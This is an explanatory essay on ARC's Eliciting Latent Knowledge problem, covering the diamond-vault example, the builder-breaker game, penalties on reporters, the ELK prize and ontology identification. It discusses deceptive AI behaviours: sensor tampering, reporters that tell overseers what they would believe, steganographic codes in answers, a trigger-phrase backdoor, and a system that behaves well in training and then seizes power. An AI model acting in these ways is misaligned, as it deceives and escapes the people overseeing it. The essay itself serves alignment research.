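A direct translator, meaning a reporter that faithfully translates the predictor's beliefs, might still let bad plans through. Readers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, soon thought of examples. In one, the vault permanently cuts its sensors off from the room and feeds them the footage they would have recorded if the vault had done nothing. Nothing that happens to the real diamond can then affect the picture, so a predictor that conserves computation may stop tracking it and reuse its model of the diamond for the one on the screen. When the owners ask whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator looks up the only diamond the predictor represents and answers yes, even if the plan also has a thief carry the real one away.

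The answer is false, but the reporter has not hidden anything. One sign that a model knows a fact is that the fact matters to its task, and the real diamond no longer matters to the forecast. The owners could instead ask whether the sensors still show the room. The predictor must represent that they don't, because that is why it can stop tracking the diamond.

A second plan, in which the vault builds another AI system smarter than the predictor, may get past that question too. An amateur who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can't foresee his moves but can foresee losing. In the same way, the predictor can't foresee what the new system will do, but it can foresee that the screen will keep showing a diamond. The predictor may never work out whether the new system tampers with anything. The owners would have needed to ask whether the plan creates a system that could tamper with the sensors.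 Each plan has a question that would expose it, but the owners began with a simple question about a diamond and have no complete list of the other questions they would need to ask.

One way to shorten the list is to ask whether the screen shows a diamond because the diamond is there and the camera is working normally, which is the explanation Christiano and colleagues care most about. In both plans the answer is no, and a predictor that represents why the screen will look normal could output that answer. The smarter system is harder because the predictor may represent only that the screen will look normal.

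Another reply is that a system can't use facts it doesn't know to deceive anyone. This holds if the same system makes the predictions and the plans, but a separate planner may have information that the predictor lacks. The vault's simple search has no knowledge of its own, but Christiano and colleagues accept that a realistic planner would include learned models, and that people would need to elicit the knowledge of each one. Another option is for the predictor, planner and reporter to share the same early layers, so that the reporter has access to whatever guided the choice of plan. Honest answers therefore seem to be enough only if they also draw on what the planner knows.

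*How is ARC planning to use ELK?* describes a more modest use for the answers than a final check on plans. ARC hopes to train AI systems according to how much people like the actions they propose. If the overseers knew everything the model knew, this would be ordinary training on human feedback. Eliciting latent knowledge would give them the information they lack, so they could judge an action's consequences before rating it.

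### Choosing whom to defer to

Rejecting a plan that loses the diamond is easier than choosing between two plans that would change the world over the next century. The owners can't just ask how good the consequences would be, because that question is not narrow, and they may not have the concepts to understand the answer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally.

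An appendix to their report offers a way round this called indirect normativity, which means specifying a procedure for finding out what is good instead of specifying the good itself. People can judge whether the next 24 hours went well for them, and whether they would trust the person they would be afterwards to take the next decision. The appendix builds its procedure on these two judgements.

A chain of three delegates shows how this works. On Monday, the AI system considers many possible futures, and the owner compares the versions of themselves in those futures. In one, the system locks the door overnight and the owner wakes up on Tuesday safe and fed. In another, the owner has missed a meal. The owner uses narrow questions to check that these future selves are as they appear, then picks the safe, fed one as the first delegate, H₁.

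H₁ then chooses H₂, who might be the owner on Wednesday after a day of reading about the problem. H₂ chooses H₃, who might instead be a friend with better judgement. H₃ says which of the actions open to the AI system on Monday would be best, and the system takes that one. Christiano and colleagues imagine a much longer chain, whose delegates grow wiser and eventually understand things that the owner could not have judged on Monday.

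Only the first choice comes from a real person. The AI system predicts all the others, which happen in futures that may never arrive, and mistakes can enter at each link:

- **From the owner to H₁.** The questions reveal a missed meal, but they may not reveal an evening with a skilled manipulator who has changed what H₁ wants.
- **From H₁ to H₂.** The system has to predict what H₁ would say if it took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues are not sure that this is a reasonable thing to ask of it.
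- **From H₂ to H₃.** H₂ inherits any earlier mistake and chooses by standards that the owner may not share. If the manipulator succeeded, H₂ may see nothing wrong with the result.

Suppose, for illustration, that each choice has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, independently of the others, and that nobody later corrects it. The chance that a chain of n choices stays sound is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 97 per cent for three choices and less than 3 per cent for a daily choice over a year. Keeping the chance at 99 per cent for the whole year would require an error rate of about one in 36,000 per choice. Real delegates might notice and repair some mistakes, which would improve these odds.

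Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could send the chain off course. They call the risk reasonable and essentially inevitable, because people already decide every day what sort of person they will be tomorrow and hope that person will judge well. This is a good reply to the worry about gradual drift, but it is less convincing about selection. In ordinary life nobody searches a huge number of possible future selves for the most appealing one, and such a search will tend to find people whose faults don't show. They notice this too, and suggest choosing a spread of possible delegates when a single favourite is unusually likely to choose badly.

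Christiano and colleagues also try to remove the AI system's incentive to manipulate. If people rated the future they lived in, the system could score well by making them easy to please, so a person outside that future does the rating. To counter hidden manipulation, as with the ten-second advertisement, they would distrust conclusions that are exceptional among similar futures. This rule could fail if, for example, people stayed sane only in air of a certain composition and pressure, and slowly lost their judgement in any other. The healthy atmosphere would be an exception among all possible atmospheres, so the rule would treat it as suspect. Christiano and colleagues would therefore make an allowance for conditions close to those in which humans have always lived.

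The system needs to keep people safe, gain resources and influence that they can later use however they decide, and wait, all of which it can do without knowing what the last delegate will think. Christiano and colleagues argue that an unaligned competitor would have to reason in much the same way about resources for future copies of itself, so the long chain of delegates should not put the honest system at much of a disadvantage. They also assume that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is relatively easy while the system pursues complicated plans, and that people are content for it to do only the basics until they have made up their minds.

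### What the problem leaves out

The chain of delegates also explains why Christiano and colleagues can set aside many familiar problems. They do not define human values or resolve their inconsistencies, because the delegates are supposed to do that. They also do not study the incentives of powerful optimisers or look for milder forms of optimisation. They do not define agency, honesty or corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it), choose a decision theory, or design a reasoner that is good at philosophy.

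Agent foundations researchers had worked on most of these problems. Christiano and colleagues expect some of them to come up again, but think it is hard to solve such a problem, or even to know what a solution should do, before a concrete situation requires one.

At least one of these problems returns in the appendix. Comparing futures that might have happened requires an account of counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. When the futures depend on what an adversary might have done, Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that finding such an account will remain an open problem even after somebody solves narrow elicitation.

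They do not think a solution would be enough for safety, and they use a deliberately silly example to show why. An AI system called Cakey is trained by baking cakes and getting marks out of ten. Once it is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give it tens for ever. To avoid this, engineers would first look for instructions that let people, with AI help, bake equally good cakes without training Cakey. The instructions might rely on a model of the world that nobody can read, so the engineers would use ELK to connect it to things people care about, such as whether anyone is alive. People would then score possible futures with something like the chain of delegates, and the engineers would train a new system on the scores.

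Christiano and colleagues suspect that much of the difficulty lies in the step involving ELK. But even if every step works perfectly, the new system could behave well throughout training and then seek power once it is in use, because training rewards good behaviour only where someone scores it.

They hope that the same techniques would help here, since in both cases training has to favour an honest system over another that scores equally well. That hope is strongest if the new system plans its change of behaviour, because it then knows the plan, and a reporter could reveal it. But a system may also have a disposition that it does not represent. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss language models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, and ask whether such a model is strategically deceptive or merely has a conditioned reflex. If it is a reflex, the model could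 honestly answer that it would never misbehave, then misbehave when somebody typed the phrase.

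## Counterexamples as the test of a proposal

The chain of delegates and the plan for replacing Cakey both assume that someone has found a way to train an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues look for one by playing a game on paper, in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a case where it fails. A researcher working alone can play both parts.

### How a round works

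The baseline strategy and its failure make up one round:

1. The builder proposes a strategy: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a test case, in which the predictor and the people who label the data reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder says which reporter training should produce in this case, namely the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, namely the human simulator.
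5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible, either by asking for more details until they contradict one another or by showing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder's argument holds, the breaker needs a new case. If it fails, the builder can often try to improve the desired reporter, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the bad one, before resorting to a new strategy.

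To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The breaker would win if the vault swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, the predictor forecast the picture correctly by accounting for the swap, and the reporter said that the diamond was still in the room. A case in which someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years would not count, because people could disagree about whether it is a robbery.

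The breaker's counterexample must be possible but need not be likely. Real predictors probably won't do tidy inference in a Bayes net, but such a predictor is logically and physically possible, so a strategy does not pass if it fails there.

Both players can start out vague. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once, and the builder adds detail only if the breaker gets stuck. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, expecting that someone could formalise it if necessary.

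A breaker's counterexample sometimes turns out to be impossible. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes a failure story in which an AI system models the world atom by atom and reads its own training data off the simulated computer, so it never has to connect atoms with the things people care about. This story fails because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano then repaired it by replacing the system with one that reasons more coarsely but could still use concepts foreign to people, so the difficulty returns.

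The game can end with a strategy that nobody can break, which is then ready for experiments. It can also end with a case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of, which weakens the intuition that the problem has a solution.

### Why a possible failure counts

The test is this strict mainly because a method may work on systems about as capable as people but fail soon after systems surpass that level, especially if it relies on people not being outwitted. Researchers might get little warning, and if AI progress is fast, they might have little time to find a replacement.

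Christiano also thinks the worst case may be easier to study than the ordinary one. Inventing one story in which an algorithm fails usually takes less time than working out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use very simple examples, since a method that works in every case must work in those too. They can also try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one.

Christiano and colleagues met many machine-learning researchers who distrusted alignment theory because theorists have no way to find out when they are wrong. They largely agree, and claim that the game does what proof does in theoretical fields and experiment does in empirical ones. It does this only partly, because a strategy passes if nobody has yet thought of a way it could fail. Christiano accepts this, and expects at best some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to break a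 method, followed by a great deal of practical work. He also likens the game to early cryptography, when people told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security.

Yudkowsky defended a similar habit in 2015. His *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, published on Arbital, a reference site that carried much writing on AI alignment, argues for predicting problems in advance because an AI system may behave well until it reaches some level of ability and then behave worse. In some of these cases the system has not formed any intention to do so beforehand, so even complete access to its earlier thoughts would not reveal the problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the connection, but say they care more about the daily work of research than the philosophy behind it and are more willing to accept odd cases that are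 possible but unlikely. They do not claim that everyone who wants to make powerful AI safe has to work this way.

*My research methodology* applies the game to alignment as a whole, where the failure to avoid is an AI system deliberately deceiving people and resisting correction. Its first three rounds lead almost directly to the vault problem. Training on human ratings of predicted videos fails if a plan hacks the cameras. Adding assistants who point out a plan's hidden consequences doesn't help if the predictor's knowledge of events off screen is too complicated to divide among them. Searching for a model that people can understand fails if nothing in the search makes that model correspond to ordinary things.

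The obvious objection is that these stories describe networks nobody will train. If real networks don't simulate physics or run inference in one enormous Bayes net, the game may reject a strategy that would have worked. Christiano replies that capable networks will probably take many steps that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence or modelling physics, even if they also do much else. A method that fails in the simple case is unlikely to work in the complicated one, and Christiano had seen no proposal that works because a system is messy. Messiness may only postpone the failure. As a caricature, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that works for tidy predictors of up to a billion parameters might work for messy ones of up to a trillion.

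This is a good reason to take a counterexample as a warning, but a weaker reason to abandon the strategy, since a method that works up to a trillion parameters could be very useful in the meantime. Christiano shares some of this doubt, giving about a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and that only empirical work will matter, and so wants theoretical and empirical research to continue together.

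### Better data

In the baseline, the labels record what people concluded from the video and the actions, so a reporter that copies people's conclusions gets a perfect score. The builder's first idea is to add cases that would fool a viewer, with correct labels from someone who knows what really happened.

That person could be a human operator, who runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then answers the questions. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person might think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer happens to check flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes the camera is fine. The operator labels the camera as tampered with. A reporter that copies the observer now gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

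The breaker answers with a better human simulator. The observer could have understood everything in the operator's trick, so a reporter that reasons like a tireless human and checks all 100 flaws also finds flaw 9. It misses only tricks that also deceive the predictor, and the direct translator misses those too. The training data therefore no longer favour the translator over the simulator. The simulator fails later, when the vault uses something that no person knows about, such as a fact about transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

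If the problem is that people know too little, AI assistants could teach them. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science", a term they use for everything from reading a book to running experiments. They generously assume that methods like debate and amplification produce assistants who honestly explain what they find. An operator who has learned the relevant physics can then stage an attack on the transistors, and a reporter limited to what people knew before they were taught will label it wrongly.

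The next counterexample is that finding an explanation people can follow may take more computation than gradient descent used to give the predictor its knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a stronger version might take much less computation than training a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. An acceptable solution can use only a little more computation than the unaligned benchmark, which limits how much people can be taught. A reporter that reasons like the best-educated people possible within that limit gets a perfect score in training, but the vault can still use a trick that those people wouldn't understand.

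To close this gap, the builder uses gradient descent to improve people's Bayes net. This speculative method, imitative generalisation, searches over possible changes to the net. A learned function estimates what people would predict, with AI help, after adopting each change. The search picks the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes people find improbable. If the search finds a model as good as the predictor's, the operator can stage and label attacks that rely on anything in that model.

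The breaker now supposes that the best model contains nothing like a diamond or a robber. People who adopt it can predict the video very well but no longer know how to answer a question about the diamond. This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the basic concepts of two models of the world, and the builder still faces the original task of connecting an unfamiliar model with familiar things. Christiano and colleagues conclude that engineers must also design training to favor one reporter over another with the same score.

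### Penalties on the reporter

A regulariser supplies such a reason. If L(R) is the reporter's average loss on the training questions, engineers can minimise

L(R) + λΩ(R)

instead, where Ω(R) is a penalty that depends on how the reporter works inside and λ sets its weight. When the direct translator and the human simulator both have zero loss, training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

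The natural first choice is to penalize a reporter's complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world and a way of reasoning with it, while a direct translator only has to record how each human concept appears in the predictor's model. Engineers could even train a reporter to answer a single question, such as where the diamond is. This would shrink the translator but not the simulator, which would still need the rest of the human model to draw its conclusions.

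The weakness is that the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator may grow with the predictor. In an invented example, the simulator always needs 10 million parameters and the translator needs one thousandth as many as the predictor.

| Predictor's parameters | Direct translator | Human simulator | Smaller reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million | 10 million | Direct translator |
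| 10 billion | 10 million | 10 million | Tie |
| 100 billion | 100 million | 10 million | Human simulator |

The order of the two reverses when the predictor reaches 10 billion parameters. If the translator needed only a millionth of the predictor's size, the reversal would come at 10 trillion parameters. The breaker's counterexample works for any fixed fraction.

A translator could grow this way if larger predictors described the world in finer terms. To count the people in a room, the translator must do more work if the predictor describes the world in molecules than if it uses solid bodies, and still more if it uses atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that this picture is unrealistic and that the refinement can't continue forever.

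They also give an exact version, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain changes in the counts as objects that drift, flicker or stand still. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of an object's cells to locate it, so the storage needed doubles when the number of cells doubles. The human simulator stores only how the object behaves, such as moving diagonally at a certain speed, and that description grows more slowly with the object's size. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

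Computation time seems better to penalise. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so the direct translator can look up the answer, while the human simulator has to do inference in the human model each time. Even looking things up may be slow in a very large predictor, such as one with 10 trillion nodes. But some inference problems are so hard that more computation always helps, and a simulator optimised to do as well as possible will keep using more. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, so it may keep its advantage as predictors grow.

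This proposal fails if the training questions involve only easy inference. Adding harder questions helps only if they are hard for the human simulator and easy for the direct translator. A question about an encrypted message doesn't help, because the predictor can't read the message either, so both reporters fail. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever set of questions would work, and they consider this counterexample much more hopeful for the builder than the earlier ones.

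Another penalty relies on the predictor computing the forecast video last. A human simulator needs the video, whereas a direct translator can use facts that the predictor established earlier. Engineers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads, as well as for its own. The human simulator would then incur a large penalty for the computation behind the video, even if reasoning like a human takes little computation. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can report the theft once the predictor has worked out that it happens. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether anything will reveal the theft.

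The breaker looks for a case where the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute what is true. A careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Suppose the predictor needs 100 units of computation to establish the rigging and 500 to establish the theft. The direct translator needs all 500. A bad reporter can stop at 100 by using the rule "say the diamond is safe if it will stay, or if people will believe that it stays". If this shortcut ever saves computation in training without causing a mistake, the penalty favours it.

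Working with many predictors is another sign that a reporter is a human simulator, and penalizing it is meant to address the problem of size. A direct translator is specific to its predictor. It may detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which gives nonsense for a predictor whose nodes mean something else. A human simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way.

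The translator's parameters also say a good deal about the predictor, and engineers can give it credit for that. They search for the simplest alternative predictor that still gives plausible answers through the same reporter. If P is the complexity of the real predictor, A that of the alternative and S that of the reporter, the penalty is

P − A + S.

Suppose again that the predictor has 100 billion parameters. The translator has 100 million and needs a predictor with at least 300 million. The simulator has 10 million and needs a predictor with only 50 million. In millions, the penalties are 100,000 − 300 + 100 = 99,800 for the translator and 100,000 − 50 + 10 = 99,960 for the simulator. The translator has the lower penalty, although it is ten times as large as the simulator.

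A reporter can escape this penalty by containing a description of the real predictor. Before each answer, it spot-checks the predictor at random against this description. If it finds a difference, it outputs nonsense; otherwise, it answers as the human simulator would. This reporter works with only one predictor, so A equals P and it is penalized only for its own size.

Memorising a predictor normally takes many parameters, but a vast predictor can have a short description, just as three rules govern any number of cells in the Game of Life. If the description takes only 5 million parameters, then P is 5, the memorising reporter's penalty is 10 + 5 = 15, and the translator's is still at least 100. A real predictor's description would not be short, because it would also have to include the world's starting state, with all the predictor's information about people. Christiano and colleagues doubt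 that this is enough to make the penalty work, but they consider the question open.

The last penalty in the sequence compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. A reporter that memorises the predictor may still give inconsistent answers. For example, people might become suspicious if they notice that, in two nearly identical situations, the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where it is obvious.

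Correlations can be more revealing. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft, which it does 1 per cent of the time. In another 1 per cent of cases, the vault tampers with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. Some actions also have a feature X, such as reading one memory location repeatedly. The predictor correctly predicts that X leads to tampering 49 per cent of the time, but people see nothing special in X and still estimate the chance of tampering at 1 per cent.

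Given X, the predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50 per cent chance of looking safe. A human who sees a safe-looking diamond thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and that both together are very unlikely. So the human simulator reports tampering in about 25 per cent of cases with X and a safe diamond in about 25 per cent, but almost never both. Unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases, a safe diamond in 1 per cent, and both in about half a per cent, as expected of unrelated events. The strong negative correlation in the human simulator's reports comes from human inference, and engineers could penalise it.

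Because a reporter doesn't know which other inputs its answers will have to fit, keeping false answers consistent might require a huge amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory that a questioner with limited computing power can verify far more by examining two witnesses who can't communicate than by examining one.

The breaker's reporter starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would expose it, and shifts the answers in the opposite direction. To do so it must know where the human model goes wrong, and running the full predictor many times to find out would take too much compute. A model of intermediate size may be enough. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹²N, a model of size 2N could reveal many human errors using very little compute by comparison. Christiano and colleagues call this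 argument "very far from watertight", and think that some consistency check may still give the direct translator a decisive advantage.

### Combinations and practical use

Several of these penalties seem to push a bad reporter to do some direct translation internally, even if it also uses shortcuts. That suggests combining the penalties with imitative generalisation. People would learn to play the training game as well as possible, with the direct translator as one of their tools. They could then discard the shortcuts and keep the translator.

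Another combination uses consistency to make the translator smaller. The reporter stores a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, instead of the exact arrangement of quarks that makes one. Training then searches for an arrangement that fits those facts. The search may just find the human simulator again unless the facts somehow exclude it. Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent, but they could describe this approach only vaguely.

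All these strategies deal with a predictor that does inference in an unfamiliar model. A predictor could also train a smaller model while it works, and that model may contain latent knowledge too. The reporter would then need to elicit knowledge from the inner model, but it might train an inner human simulator instead, since that would score just as well. Christiano and colleagues set this case aside until the simpler one is solved.

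"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" still recommends using strategies with known counterexamples if a powerful system arrives with no time to prepare. The plan is to train many reporters with different data and penalties, and to treat an action as dangerous if any reporter mentions tampering. A reporter that fails on new cases will most likely fail by saying what a human would think, so a reporter that disagrees with the human and raises an alarm deserves attention. The report predicts that this would help with ordinary predictors, but is pessimistic about systems that train or search for themselves.

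### The prize

Readers began sending in strategies soon after the report appeared in December 2021, and Christiano answered four of them with counterexamples before the end of the month. In January 2022, Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited anyone to submit a strategy. A strategy would earn $5,000 if it survived every counterexample so far, so that defeating it required something new. ARC would pay up to $50,000 for a promising idea that it had not considered or that took a new idea to break. It gave smaller prizes to four earlier proposals, including $5,000 to David Dalrymple and $3,000 to Ramana Kumar. *Consider trying the ELK contest*, a forum post, says that ARC mainly wanted to find researchers to hire.

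The rules combined the breaker's previous assumptions into one very difficult case. The predictor is enormous but has a short description, and translating it is arbitrarily complicated and slow. The human simulator can easily answer every training question. The predictor sometimes computes what people will believe before it computes the truth. Some tampering leaves no clue that anyone could ever find, and looks nothing like detectable tampering. Entrants had to propose a strategy that works when all of this is true, or show that some of the assumptions conflict. This case is harder to defend than an unlikely case that needs only one odd assumption, because it needs many.

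The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards to eight of them. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody won $50,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, though most explored approaches its researchers had already considered. Nearly all the entrants had started from the same report, so their agreement is weak evidence about how many other ideas there are.

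Many entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the picture is the same. A bad reporter can satisfy this by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to choose among stories that fit the picture. ARC had already published this counterexample, so the best of these entries received honourable mentions. Proposals to penalise a reporter if another network could easily turn it into a model of human behaviour also received honourable mentions. The counterexample to these is that training might produce a human simulator so scrambled that adapting it is no easier than starting from scratch.

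The largest group of prizewinners wanted the answers to be useful to a second AI system, for instance one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations from them. Random stories would not help it much, but a reporter can hide information in its choice of words, as system A hid messages in pictures of cats. Entrants responded by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The breaker then needed a more elaborate code that uses facts nobody can check from the video, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a real extra assumption, so it paid prizes for proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

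Sam Marks, who received $20,000 in the first round, proposed that a reporter's answers should not jump when the world changes only slightly. For example, a robber might raise a fake screen faster in each of a series of thefts. The camera just catches the movement in the ninth attempt but misses it in the tenth, when the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answer both times, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The difficulty is measuring how slight a change is. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its activations but greatly changes what they mean, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

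Another family of proposals tried to limit how much of the predictor a reporter can see. If the reporter chooses what to read, the careful robber counterexample applies again, because a few activations may determine what people will believe without determining what is true. If engineers fix the places in advance, an honest reporter may not find what it needs, since a predictor may store the same fact in different places at different times. Compressing the predictor's state first, so that too little remains to reconstruct the video, has a similar weakness, because one very efficient way to compress it is to keep only what a human would conclude.

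Abram Demski suggested testing a reporter by intervention. Engineers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one answer, for instance from "the diamond is safe" to "stolen", then rerun the later steps and ask people whether the other answers still made sense. This would be a good test if each answer depended on a few fixed places in the predictor. In the breaker's counterexample, the bad reporter uses one small part of the state as a signal. When the engineers' search alters the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "pretend the diamond is gone", and gives answers a human would find plausible if that were true. Changing the signal is easier than changing the predictor's real picture of the vault, so the search finds it first.

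Some entrants hoped to keep a reporter honest by starting to train it early, when the predictor is simple and direct translation is easy, and then updating both in small steps. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers share this hope. The breaker supposes that the predictor at some point begins to reason in an entirely new way, which it gives little weight at first. Direct translation then requires a whole new section of the reporter at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler. The reporter would then be honest about some of what the predictor knows and answer as a human would about the rest.

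ARC judged each entry and supplied the counterexample that broke it. It admitted that this involved many fuzzy judgement calls and that its standards changed somewhat between the two halves of the contest. The contest mainly lengthened the list of assumptions the breaker needs.

### The forecasts of 2021

Christiano and his two co-authors disagreed about how likely it was that a worst-case solution exists, and Christiano put the chance at about 50 per cent. He also gave a 25 per cent chance that major progress within a year would change their whole picture of the problem. Together they expected that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to a solution or understand much better what made the problem difficult.

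No strategy had survived the game by then. In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, roughly the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to. ARC called this formalisation an open problem central to its approach to ELK. A generous judge might count the change of direction as the major progress Christiano had in mind, but it replaced one open problem with another and did not explain why the first was hard. In 2025 the LessWrong forum's page on ELK still described it as an open problem, and listed three new posts by David Matolcsi on obstacles in ARC's agenda.

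The 50 per cent forecast is harder to score, because the only way to show that a solution exists is to find one. In *My research methodology*, Christiano attributes similar odds for the wider alignment problem to "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One is that theorists who work on a clean problem for long enough usually either solve it or learn why they can't. For ELK, the closest thing to an explanation of why they can't is the set of proofs that Friedl and colleagues published in 2026. These proofs do not rule out training methods that can choose between equally capable agents, which is the kind of method the builder had been looking for.

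## Matching an AI's concepts to human concepts

Ontology identification means finding which parts of an AI system's model of the world correspond to the concepts in a human's model. The attempts to improve the reporter's training data all ran into this problem, because people ended up with an accurate model that did not include the concept of a diamond.

Christiano and colleagues do not think people would be helpless at that point. As a comparison, they imagine that the aliens who simulate our universe give us the simulation's code, a computer that can run it and a program that turns the result into video. Working out the rules from scratch might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. Someone who could watch the code run beside the video might match the code to everyday things in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they had it.

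To turn people's recognition of the right correspondence into a loss function, engineers need to know how people would tell it from a wrong one in any model they received. Without that, a search for a reporter that fits the labelled cases can still produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues have no general definition of the right correspondence. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's model both forecast well because each matches reality somehow, so a translator should go from the predictor's model to reality, and from reality to the human's model.

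In the standard example of a mismatch, people think in terms of solid objects and the AI system in terms of atoms or vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful for inventing test cases but unlikely in practice. A system might also work at a higher level than people do, and forecast societies from laws about how ideas spread without representing what any one person believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where a person would not recognise the system's internal quantities as abstractions. In 2021, large language models already looked a little like this to them, since people could make sense of some of the internal structure but a great deal of it remained unclear. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

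### Earlier versions of the problem

Researchers in agent foundations had reached the same problem by asking what happens to an agent's goals when its model of the world changes. The earliest account Christiano and colleagues know of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), written at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI.

De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, the goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. A goal about the agent's own sensor readings would still apply after the switch, but de Blanc rejects this solution because the readings are only a proxy for the state of the world,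 and the agent may manipulate them.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U a utility function, which gives each state in O₀ a number for how good it is. Suppose a map φ takes each state in O₁ to a state in O₀, or to a spread of probabilities over several. The agent can then rate a new state s by

U(φ(s)),

averaging where φ is uncertain. To choose φ, de Blanc looks for maps in both directions that let each model stand in for the other, an idea that computer scientists call bisimulation. If someone translates a state from O₁ to O₀, predicts there what an action will do and translates the result back, they should get nearly the same prediction as they would from O₁ directly. Predicted sensor readings should agree too. A search program then looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total discrepancy.

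In the only test, the agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best maps between the two models from ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old inner ones, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is fair for the old model, whose inner places come back correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but the new model's middle place comes back only 28 per cent of the time.

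The map φ acts as a direct translator, because it maps the states of an unfamiliar model to those of a familiar one. But de Blanc worked with both models written out as tables of transition probabilities, which nobody has for a trained network, and describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. Christiano and colleagues think it would fail on a counterexample like those that defeated their penalties on reporters, though de Blanc had not claimed to solve the worst case.

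Christiano and colleagues also list Nate Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), another MIRI paper, among the earlier treatments. They think Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* contains essentially the human simulator counterexample. Yudkowsky focused on bad labels and on the overseer being part of the world the system models, while they focused on the danger that the human model is the simpler one to copy. Taylor's team had suggested learning a measure of distance between possible worlds, under which worlds change slowly and nearby worlds respond similarly to any input. Christiano and colleagues liked the intuition but could not build a strategy on it.

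John Wentworth posed the pointers problem in 2020. What a person cares about, such as whether a friend is happy, is a latent variable in that person's model of the world. The problem is to find which functions, if any, of which variables in the environment or in another model correspond to that latent variable. Wentworth thought this was most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right training goal.

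Christiano and colleagues regard the pointers problem as essentially the same as ontology identification, and they write that anyone who finds ELK important should give MIRI's researchers significant credit for working on it long before. They also describe some differences from earlier work. They want answers only in cases as clear as sensor tampering, while earlier writers often discussed borderline cases and hoped for a translation good enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. They ask about a model trained by gradient descent, not an agent like de Blanc's that revises its ontology as it learns. They assume less about the predictor's internals, which may not resemble a world model at all.

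Some researchers doubt that the problem deserves so much attention. *How are you dealing with ontology identification*, a forum post, likens it to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats the rest across all conceivable problems. Every learning method that works gets around those theorems, and thinking about them does little to help anyone build such a method. The comparison would hold if the world led different learners to the same concepts anyway. Two theories from 2025 propose conditions under which that happens.

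### Natural latents

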